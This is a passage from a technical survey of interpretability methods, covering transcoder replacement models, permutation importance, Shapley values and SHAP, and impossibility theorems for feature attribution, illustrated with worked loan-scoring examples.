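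They also made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct the layers better, did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and worse on their size. A graph is therefore most trustworthy for steps that span few layers and that someone has checked in the original model.

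### Neurons in place of transcoders

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and the case for them depends on the claim that ordinary neurons make poor building blocks. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this claim by building replacement models from neurons. For each token, they kept the neurons in each layer with the largest activations, usually 32 to 128 of them, and set the rest to zero. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features.

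Pruning alone worked badly. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the layer's average output. Training a linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still higher than theirs. The same pattern held for other models. Adding more terms to the correction improved reconstruction but did not lower the KL divergence. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve the reconstruction of a layer's output without affecting the model's predictions.

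The comparison is not quite even, because the correction was trained directly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained to reduce only reconstruction error and the number of active features. Transcoders might do better with a similar correction. The ranking also depends on the measure, since one set of transcoders for Gemma had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons when 10 to 100 features were active per token.

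Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output weights both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, these made up 37.1% of the features but 82.8% of all activations. In Gemma 3 1B, the figures were 5.9% and 57.9%.

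They compared Jacobians to see which features reflect the layer's actual calculation. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how fast each output number changes with each input number. Comparing Jacobians can reveal an error that comparing outputs misses. For the approved applicant, with inputs ordered A, B, C, the Jacobian of the loan network's hidden layer has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The stand-in based on C has the rows (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Both produce the same activations, but the cosine similarity between their Jacobians is only 1/3.

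In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer was about 0.3. The neuron features, which copy the layer's neurons, reached the same value alone, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. So the transcoder responds to small changes in its input quite differently from the layer it imitates, and nearly all the agreement comes from the neuron features. The measure favors these features, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons. It also covers only very small changes.

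Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features that match these neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. No other transcoder features had a strong effect.

Neuron features are also more reproducible. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for features that appeared in both. With about 32,000 features, roughly 94% of neuron features recurred, compared with 9% of the others. With a million features, the shares were about 91% and 1%. It is hard to argue that a feature belongs to the original network rather than the transcoder if it disappears after retraining the transcoder.

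But transcoders represented fine-grained concepts much better than neurons did. For 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each pair. They checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair. For Gemma 3 4B, the text did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for almost none of the neurons. The advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. Of two transcoders for Qwen-3 4B that detected the pairs about equally well, one passed this check for 21.7% of pairs and the other for 2.6%.

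Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that each respond to several things. Some transcoder features combine two to four neurons to represent "red" cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features. A transcoder may supply a concept that people easily understand but the model never uses as a unit.

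### Why published figures are hard to compare

Some published figures for replacement models are far higher than 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen-3 models store, update and retrieve facts about a user. Its replacement models gave the same top token as the originals in 97.3% to 98.7% of cases. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8.

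| Original model | Inputs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | Varied text; original right but under 80% confident | Top-1 agreement, no error terms | 50% |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | 50 prompts for each of three memory tasks | Top-1 agreement | 97.3% to 98.7% |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Same prompts, 100 tokens compared | KL divergence | 0.0004 to 0.0026 |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Approximate figure for both models | Replacement score | about 0.8 |
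| GPT-2 | The prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" | Replacement score | 0.77 |

The prompts alone could explain much of the gap between 50% and 98%. Mao and colleagues measured agreement at a single position, right after a fixed opening that restricts what can follow. In the updating task, for example, the model has to choose between ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. The 18-layer model was tested on open-ended text with the easy cases removed. There were also only 150 prompts per model, so the difference between 97.3% and 98.7% is two prompts.

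Error terms matter even more, and Mao and colleagues' description of the test doesn't specify whether the replacement models included them. If they included error terms computed for the prompt being tested, the agreement would be perfect apart from rounding, however poor the transcoders were. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined Qwen-3 transcoders from the same published collection and describe those for the 4B model as weak.

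A replacement score of 0.8 means that 80% of the influence in a graph avoids the error terms. It does not mean that the replacement model would predict the right token 80% of the time without them. Draye and colleagues tried to train for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable, so training still usually minimises reconstruction error instead.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative than comparisons across studies. Shabalin and Piotrowski evaluated pruned neurons and transcoders on the same models and web text, so easier prompts cannot explain the neurons' lower KL divergence.

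## Importance scores and the quantities they measure

An importance score gives each feature a single number, so it is quicker to read than a tree or a graph of a network's layers. The number may measure how much removing the feature changes one prediction, how much scrambling the feature's values lowers a model's accuracy across a whole dataset, or the feature's share of the gap between one prediction and a reference score. For the loan scorer, these quantities rank income and debt differently, and one of them assigns importance to a feature that the scorer never uses.

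### Deletion scores

A deletion score is the change in the model's output when someone replaces one feature with a reference value:

deletion score of j = f(x) − f(x with feature j at its reference value).

The approved applicant scores 0.9, and the reference value of every feature is 0. Removing steady income (A) lowers the score to 0.1, so A gets 0.80. Removing low debt (B) lowers it to 0.4, so B gets 0.50. C gets 0.

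Each score correctly measures the effect of changing that feature alone. But the scores add up to 1.30, as do LIME's most local coefficients, which have the same values, because A and B each get the whole 0.5 that depends on both. Removing all the features at once lowers the model's score by only 0.80, so deletion scores are not shares of the prediction, though bar charts often make them look that way.

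### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures a feature's value to a model's accuracy. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) recount in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. Someone shuffles one column of the dataset, so that each row receives another row's value, and leaves the model and the other columns alone. The importance is the rise in average error,

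Iⱼ = (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with shuffled feature j)) − (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where yᵢ is the correct answer for row i and L measures the error.

Suppose the loan scores are exactly right, so that the error before shuffling is zero, and L is the squared error. Shuffling A changes its value for half of the applicants. The score then moves by 0.3 if debt is high and by 0.8 if it is low, so the importance of A is

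½ × (½ × 0.3² + ½ × 0.8²) = 0.1825.

Shuffling B also changes its value for half of the applicants, but it changes the score only for those with a steady income, by 0.5. The importance of B is ½ × ½ × 0.5² = 0.0625, and that of C is 0. If L counts wrong decisions instead, A and B are equally important, because shuffling either one changes the decision for a quarter of the applicants.

A feature can have zero permutation importance and still affect every prediction. For example, a lender might add a random bonus, unrelated to repayment, to each applicant's score. Shuffling the bonuses among applicants leaves the average error the same because the bonuses were already random, but removing an applicant's bonus changes that applicant's score.

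The result also describes one model, not the data in general. The earlier networks, which replace A in the formula with aA + (1 − a)C, score every real applicant correctly for any value of a. The permutation importance of A is 0.1825a², and C's is 0.1825(1 − a)². As a goes from 0 to 1, A's importance therefore rises from 0 to 0.1825 with no change in accuracy. For this reason, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) proposes "model class reliance", the range of a feature's importance across all models that predict nearly as well as the best one.

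### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and v(S) is the score the model gives when only the features in the set S are known. Starting from an empty set, someone adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes v. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

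φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S without feature j, |S| is the number of features in S and M is the total number. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features before j are exactly those in S.

To apply this to the loan applicant, we set unknown features to 0. C never adds anything, so only the order of A and B matters.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
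|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The values add up to 0.80, the difference between this applicant's score and the score of 0.1 for an applicant with all features at zero. The shared 0.5 now counts once, split equally between the two features.

Shapley values can have the opposite sign from deletion scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, deleting either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so each symptom has a deletion score of −3. The Shapley value averages a symptom's effect over the two orders in which the symptoms can be added. The first symptom added raises the score by 5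 and the second lowers it by 3, so each has a Shapley value of +1.

Four requirements, or axioms, lead to this formula and no other. Merrick and Taly (2019) state them in *The Explanation Game*:

- **Dummy:** a player who never changes v gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two players who always contribute the same amount get the same value.
- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the total payoff.
- **Linearity:** if v is a weighted sum of two payoff functions, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

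All four axioms are requirements on v, not on the model f. They determine how to divide a payoff once v is fixed, but a model needs a value for every input, and the axioms don't determine how to handle the unknown ones. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this freedom in choosing v makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice, because different choices give very different explanations.

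### Choosing a baseline

The simplest way to fill in unknown features is to take their values from one baseline input. Sundararajan and Najmi call the result Baseline Shapley. Each of the four kinds of real applicant can serve as the baseline for the approved applicant.

| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steady income, high debt | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |
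| No steady income, low debt | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income, high debt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Steady income, low debt | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 0.375 | 0.3375 | 0.1875 | 0 |

Low debt gets anywhere from none to all of the credit, although the model and the applicant are the same in every row. Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. For a refused applicant, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, so that the explanation credits only features the applicant can change. The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline and readers have to know what it was.

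The last row uses the average over the whole population instead of a single applicant. It compares the approved applicant's 0.9 with the average score of 0.375, which no applicant receives. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the average prediction may be something nobody expected or could have received.

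### Two treatments of correlated features

There are two ways to use a population as the baseline. The interventional version, which produced the last row above, draws the unknown features from the population without regard to the known ones. The observational version averages the model's output only over members of the population who share the known features. If we know only that an applicant has lived long at their address (C = 1), the interventional average is still 0.375. The observational average is 0.65, because everyone with C = 1 also has a steady income.

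| Known features | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| A | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.375 | 0.65 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the interventional version, C never changes v. A adds 0.65 − 0.375 = 0.275 if it comes before B and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it comes after, for an average of 0.3375. B adds 0.125 before A and 0.25 after it, for an average of 0.1875.

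In the observational version, all six orders of the three features matter. A adds 0.275 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.4 in the order B, A, C. In the other three orders C comes before A, so A adds nothing. The Shapley value of A is

(0.275 + 0.275 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.158.

C gets the same value, because it carries the same information about real applicants. B adds 0.125 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.25 in the other four, so it gets

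(2 × 0.125 + 4 × 0.25) / 6 = 0.208.

Debt now ranks above income, and C gets as much credit as A.

| Score for the approved applicant | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion to zero | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Shapley, zero baseline | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Shapley, population, interventional | 0.3375 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Shapley, population, observational | 0.158 | 0.208 | 0.158 | 0.525 |

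The observational scores also depend on which features an analyst includes. If C is left out, the scores of A and B go back to 0.3375 and 0.1875. Including C therefore reverses the order of A and B, with no change to the model or the applicants. A and C together then get 0.317, less than A gets when C is left out. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for any duplicated feature and warn that it could lead two fairness audits of the same model to produce different figures.

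### How SHAP estimates Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's method and software for explaining predictions with Shapley values. It writes the explanation as a small linear surrogate,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M,

where zⱼ is 1 if feature j is known and 0 if not, and φ₀ is the average prediction. LIME uses the same form. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and gives a perturbation with s known features the weight

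π = (M − 1) / [K × s × (M − s)],

where K is the number of different sets of s features. This version is called Kernel SHAP. With ten features, a perturbation with one known feature or nine has a weight of 0.1, while one with five has a weight of about 0.0014. The weights are infinite when no features are known and when all are, so the surrogate must match both the average prediction and the actual one. LIME has no such constraint, and with equal weights its surrogate gave the approved applicant 0.78 instead of 0.9.

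The exact calculation uses every set of features, and there are 1,024 sets for ten features and over a billion for thirty. With M features, the regression alone takes a number of steps that grows as 2ᴹ + M³. Estimating v for one set also requires averaging over baselines, so ten features and 100 baselines require about 100,000 runs of the model. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples only some of the sets, which adds random error. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer runs than an older sampling method for the same accuracy.

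For neural networks, they also propose Deep SHAP, which is faster because it computes contributions for small parts of the network and passes them back layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the result depends on how the network carries out its calculation. For the product x₁x₂x₃, with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, each feature has a Shapley value of ⅓. Deep SHAP would give ¼, ¼ and ½ for a network that multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, but ½, ¼ and ¼ for one that multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, although both networks always have the same output.

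More fundamentally, SHAP's definition and its usual estimates measure different things. Lundberg and Lee define v observationally, as the expected prediction given the known features. To make this computable, Kernel SHAP assumes that the features are independent, which gives the interventional version. For the loan applicant, the definition gives C a score of 0.158, while Kernel SHAP gives it 0.

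Estimating the observational version directly is hard because it requires the distribution of the unknown features for every set of known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi tried it with a linear model of diabetes progression, using the records of 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but the other seven also got nonzero scores. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise so that no two patients shared an exact value, any single feature was enough to identify the patient, and all ten got identical scores. Averaging over patients with similar values reduces this problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be.

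### True to the model or true to the data?

The interventional version never gives credit to a feature that the model ignores, but it runs the model on combinations that don't occur. The observational version avoids those combinations but gives credit to C. Janzing and colleagues argued for the interventional version in 2019, as did Sundararajan and Najmi. Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including both inventors of SHAP, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose.

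To show when it is better to be true to the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them in that order with the average value, and watched the predicted risk. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to certain in advance, though. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is

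φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ),

where βⱼ is its coefficient and μⱼ its average. That is exactly how much the output changes when the average replaces the feature. The test does show that observational scores are a poor guide to what would change this model's output.

Their example of being true to the data used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to put weight on one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Observational scores spread credit over the whole group and identified more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did. But interventional scores did about as well when the researchers used a model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the observational scores took six hours. Even when the question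 is about the data, changing the model may be better than changing the scores.

Observational scores may also help detect proxies. Chen and colleagues found that body mass index received credit in a model of five-year mortality that didn't use it, because it was correlated with features the model did use. An auditor could use such scores to look for indirect reliance on a protected characteristic. But the same scores could lead people to accuse a lender of using a feature it had left out, which resembles Rudin's complaint about the analysis of race in COMPAS scores.

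Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the versions a "catch-22". They point out that a developer can exploit the interventional version by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the unrealistic ones Kernel SHAP generates.

Some proposed corrections add information about the world. Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley Values*, allow only certain orders of the features, such as those in which causes come before their effects. If people stay at an address because they have a steady income, A must come before C. Averaging over the three remaining orders gives A 0.317, B 0.208 and C 0. If instead a stable address helps people keep a steady income, C gets 0.317 and A gets 0, even though the scorer uses A and not C. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

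*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) suggests a compromise called JBshap, which multiplies the model's output by the probability of the input before dividing the product among the features. The product is zero for impossible applicants. With the all-zero baseline, the approved applicant's scores are 0.079 for A, 0.042 for B and 0.079 for C. C still gets credit because the method gives a feature zero only if neither the model nor the probability of the input depends on it.

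Researchers still use both versions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares them on four prediction tasks based on US census data, and describes them in the same terms, truth to the model and truth to the data.

### Shuffling forces a model to extrapolate

Permutation importance has the same difficulty with correlated features. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical dataset with columns for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men, and the importance score then includes the model's errors on those records.

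To measure how correlation between features affects importance scores, researchers generated data from a formula with ten features, five of which had a coefficient of 1. When all the features were independent, the scores from random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. The researchers then gave two of the five a correlation of 0.9. The scores from forests and neural networks now ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The scores from linear models still ranked all ten correctly.

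Hooker and Mentch conclude that the inflated scores come from extrapolation. Shuffling one of two correlated features creates combinations far from any training example, where a flexible model's output can be almost anything. The loan network with a = 2, for example, is perfect on real applicants, but its permutation importance for A is 0.73, four times the value for the original scorer. The 2021 version of their paper, written with Zhou, includes the phrase "unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation" in its title.

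Borgonovo, Cappelli, Rudin and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to Boston-area house prices, and it explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. Shuffling the feature for large residential plots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so the model with the shuffled feature did far worse than guessing the average price for every house.

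SHAP had similar trouble with this regression. For a house with a price of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the property tax rate got a score of 448, based partly on a prediction of about −1,000. The problem was smaller for a neural network and a random forest on the same data, although shuffling still inflated some of the network's scores several times over. A regression with many products of features is especially prone to wild extrapolation, so these figures show how bad the problem can get rather than its usual size.

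Borgonovo and colleagues propose shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. They first transform each feature to a normal distribution, which keeps the new values within the range of the data. They prove that the shuffled data follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on one another. This method reduced the importance of the large plots from 220 to 0.72, while another version, which generates artificial copies of the features, reduced it only to 54.

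Restricted shuffling removes the absurd inputs, but it also changes what the score measures. In the loan data, C predicts A perfectly, so restricted shuffling leaves A unchanged and its importance is 0. B's importance stays at 0.0625. Borgonovo and colleagues say that their scores measure the information that only one feature carries, which is zero for A. But someone who reads the score as the scorer's reliance on income would wrongly conclude that the scorer doesn't rely on it.

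Another remedy is to remove a feature, train a new model and compare the errors. For the loan data, a new model without A would use C instead, and its error would not rise. The error would rise by 0.031 without B and by 0.091 without both A and C, so the importance of income appears only when its duplicate is also removed. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features together for this reason. Retraining avoids extrapolation, but it takes more computation and shows how much a new model's accuracy depends on a feature, not how the original model uses it.

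### Misleading rankings with independent features

Some objections to Shapley values apply even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features together, each of which averages zero across the population. The expected product stays at zero until every feature is known, so only the last feature added can change it. All the features therefore get equal shares. For example, if there are two features with values 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each gets 0.5.

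Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. They consider rules that guarantee a prediction but would no longer do so if any condition were removed. These rules are like anchors with 100% precision. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one such rule, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that, for the same prediction, the exact Shapley value can be zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one.

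A second invented scorer shows how this can happen. It gives every existing customer a score of 0.5. New customers get 0.4 if they have another loan and 0.8 if they don't. All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 0.55. For an existing customer who has another loan, being an existing customer is relevant because it guarantees the score of 0.5, and the other loan is irrelevant.

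| Order | Existing customer adds | Other loan adds |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customer first | 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Other loan first | 0.5 − 0.45 = +0.05 | 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 |
| Shapley value | 0 | −0.05 |

The method assigns no importance to the feature that determines the score and all of it to the feature that makes no difference for this customer. The arithmetic is correct, because existing customers score slightly below average overall but slightly above average among people with another loan, and the two effects cancel.

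*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes/no functions for which Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. The proof does not establish how often this happens in trained models, and the paper leaves which functions are affected to further research. Such rankings are errors only if logical relevance is accepted as the standard. A Shapley value averages a feature's effects over many partly known inputs, so it can be zero even when the individual effects are not. But most people who see a ranking of features probably assume it describes the prediction in front of them, so a ranking that departs from logical relevance could mislead them.

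Huang and Marques-Silva propose replacing Shapley values with a measure that respects relevance, and they expect it to be efficient to compute for models such as decision trees. This would fix the second scorer but would not settle the dispute about correlated features. For the approved loan applicant, C is irrelevant if the guarantee must cover every combination of features, but it becomes relevant if the guarantee must cover only real applicants, because the rule "low debt and long at the address" then also guarantees approval.

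*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. By this standard, SHAP values are not informative about decision trees in general, but they are informative if the reader already knows that the tree is shallow.

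## What can be concluded from an importance score

A correctly computed importance score measures one precisely defined quantity, such as how far a feature moves the prediction from the average. Readers often want to know something else, and conclude from the score that raising the feature would raise the model's output, that the model does not rely on a feature whose importance is near zero, or that the feature with the largest score is the reason for the decision. The first two conclusions can be false even for a model with a single feature.

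### Four models with the same prediction

Suppose the only feature, x, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the input to explain is x = 0.75. The model f(x) = x predicts 0.75 for this input. Its average prediction is 0.5, so x has a Shapley value of +0.25 with the population as the baseline.

A second model, g, returns 0.25 when x is below 0.5 and 1.5 − x when x is 0.5 or more. It also predicts 0.75 for this input and 0.5 on average, so x again gets an importance score of +0.25. But if x rises to 0.80, the output of f rises to 0.80 while the output of g falls to 0.70.

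| Model | Output below 0.5 | Output from 0.5 up | Average output | Shapley value at 0.75 | Output at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | x | x | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.80 |
| g | 0.25 | 1.5 − x | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.70 |
| h | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| k | 0.75 | x | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 |

A Shapley value of +0.25 is therefore compatible with a rise, a fall or no change in the output. In the last row, x has a Shapley value of zero, although a small change in x has the same effect on k as on f. All these values are correct. Each compares the output of 0.75 with the model's average output, which depends on outputs far from this input, while the effect of a small change depends only on outputs close to it.

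The same problem affects advice to loan applicants. An applicant with no steady income and high debt gets 0.1 from the loan scorer. Paying off the debt would not change this score, because low debt raises the score only for people with a steady income. High debt still has a Shapley value of −0.0625 when measured against the population, because half of the population has a steady income. The negative value wrongly suggests that paying off the debt would help this applicant.

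### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, proved that such failures are possible at any input and for a wide range of models. Their theorem covers every scoring method with two properties:

- **Completeness** (the efficiency axiom for Shapley values): the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where E is the average over the baseline.
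- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, every feature gets the score that its own function would give it alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its input and baseline values. With one feature, completeness alone fixes the score at f(x) − E[f(X)], so no complete method can distinguish f from g.

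The proof shows that a model can behave in any given way near the input and still receive any given score. Suppose a model returns x from 0.5 up and a constant c below 0.5. Its average output is 0.375 + c/2, so the Shapley value at 0.75 is 0.375 − c/2. Setting c to 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25 gives scores of +0.25, 0 or −0.25, while the model's behaviour near 0.75 stays the same. The scores also stay the same if the model returns 1.5 − x from 0.5 up, even though its output near 0.75 then falls as x rises.

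"No better than random guessing" has an exact meaning here. Someone sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Specificity is the probability that they correctly answer "rises", taking the worst case among models that rise. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for "falls". The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 50% for both, and always answering "falls" achieves 0% and 100%. Models f and g show why nobody can do better. A person who answers "falls" with probability p on seeing +0.25 must do so for both models, so they are right about g with probability p and about f with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1.

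The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously, or at least take many values, and the baseline must include some values outside the small range the question is about. A single training example outside that range can be enough. Second, the set of possible models must contain functions with the behaviour in question near the input and two linear pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy this. They cannot jump as g does at 0.5, but they can represent a version of g whose lower half is replaced with the line 3x − 0.5, which leaves the average unchanged.

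Linear models do not satisfy the second condition, and a reader can work out a feature's slope from its score, though not from the sign alone. At x = 0.25, the Shapley value for f is −0.25 even though raising x raises the output. Dividing this value by x minus its average, which is also −0.25, gives the correct slope of 1. But this works only if the reader knows that the model is linear.

Under the theorem's conditions, complete and linear scores cannot guarantee better than guessing on two practical questions. One is whether a person should raise or lower a feature to get a different decision (advice of this kind is called recourse). The other is whether the output changes with a spurious feature, meaning one the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

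Considering only very small changes to the input does not make SHAP or Integrated Gradients more reliable, because their scores still depend on the distant baseline. The plain gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, but it may be useless for the larger changes that recourse usually involves.

People do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. The theorem does not cover this case directly, because a criterion is either applied or dropped and so is not a continuous feature. But the earlier scorer for existing and new customers shows that a yes/no feature can also have a Shapley value of zero and still change the output. *Regional Explanations*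 (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) likewise reports that Shapley values and LIME do not reliably detect locally important features, even when the computation is exact and the features are independent.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a score can answer a particular question about a model. In the 2025 paper now titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation reveals anything substantial about the model beyond its prediction. Their test is whether the explanation reduces the Rademacher complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction, given what the reader already knows.

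It measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. To compute it, draw n inputs at random and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose outputs best match the labels, and average the result over many draws:

R = E[max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)],

where σᵢ is the label of input i. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel out on average. A set with two constant functions, one always +1 and the other always −1, has a complexity of 0.5 for two inputs. Half of the time both labels are the same and one of the functions matches them perfectly. Otherwise each function gets one right and one wrong.

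An explanation can rule out some functions without being informative. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero everywhere except at a split. Learning that the gradient is zero at an input rules out trees that split there, but the remaining trees can fit noise just as well as before.

The main results, for continuous features, depend on what the reader already knows about the model.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
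|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP values | Any decision tree | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Any decision tree | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | (no such result for trees) | Any decision tree |

A differentiable function can have a given slope at one input and a different slope right next to it, so we can't infer from its gradient at that input how it behaves at others. Limiting how steep the function can be is not enough to prevent this. The slope must also change slowly, which is roughly what bounded curvature means.

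SHAP uses outputs from much more of the input space, so its failure is more surprising. The SHAP values for an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that input. If features vary continuously, a randomly drawn input almost never shares a value with that input. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore put each randomly drawn input in its own tiny leaf, output the correct label for it, and still use other leaves to produce the required SHAP values. A shallow tree doesn't have enough leaves to do this.

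SHAP values can be uninformative even for a model without interactions between features. If the model is a sum of trees that each use one feature, a feature's SHAP value equals its contribution minus its average contribution. But this applies only to the feature's current value, and a sufficiently deep tree may give a completely different contribution at a slightly higher value.

An anchor with 100% precision avoids this problem because it guarantees the same decision throughout a region. If its precision is even slightly lower, a deep enough tree can have exceptions anywhere in that region.

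### Are trained networks as awkward as the worst case?

These results concern what some model in a large set could do, and a bank is unlikely to choose a decision function full of arbitrary jumps. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) respond to this objection in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, saying that the applicant cannot assume the function is well-behaved. This is a fair point about what the applicant knows, but it doesn't show how often real scores mislead.

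Bilodeau and colleagues consider very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. They report that the sign of a complete and linear score contradicts the slope at x = 1 for at least a quarter of these models. The proportion depends heavily on the baseline, however. For n = 2, the sign is wrong for about 31% of models when the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, but for only about 2% when it is always 0.8.

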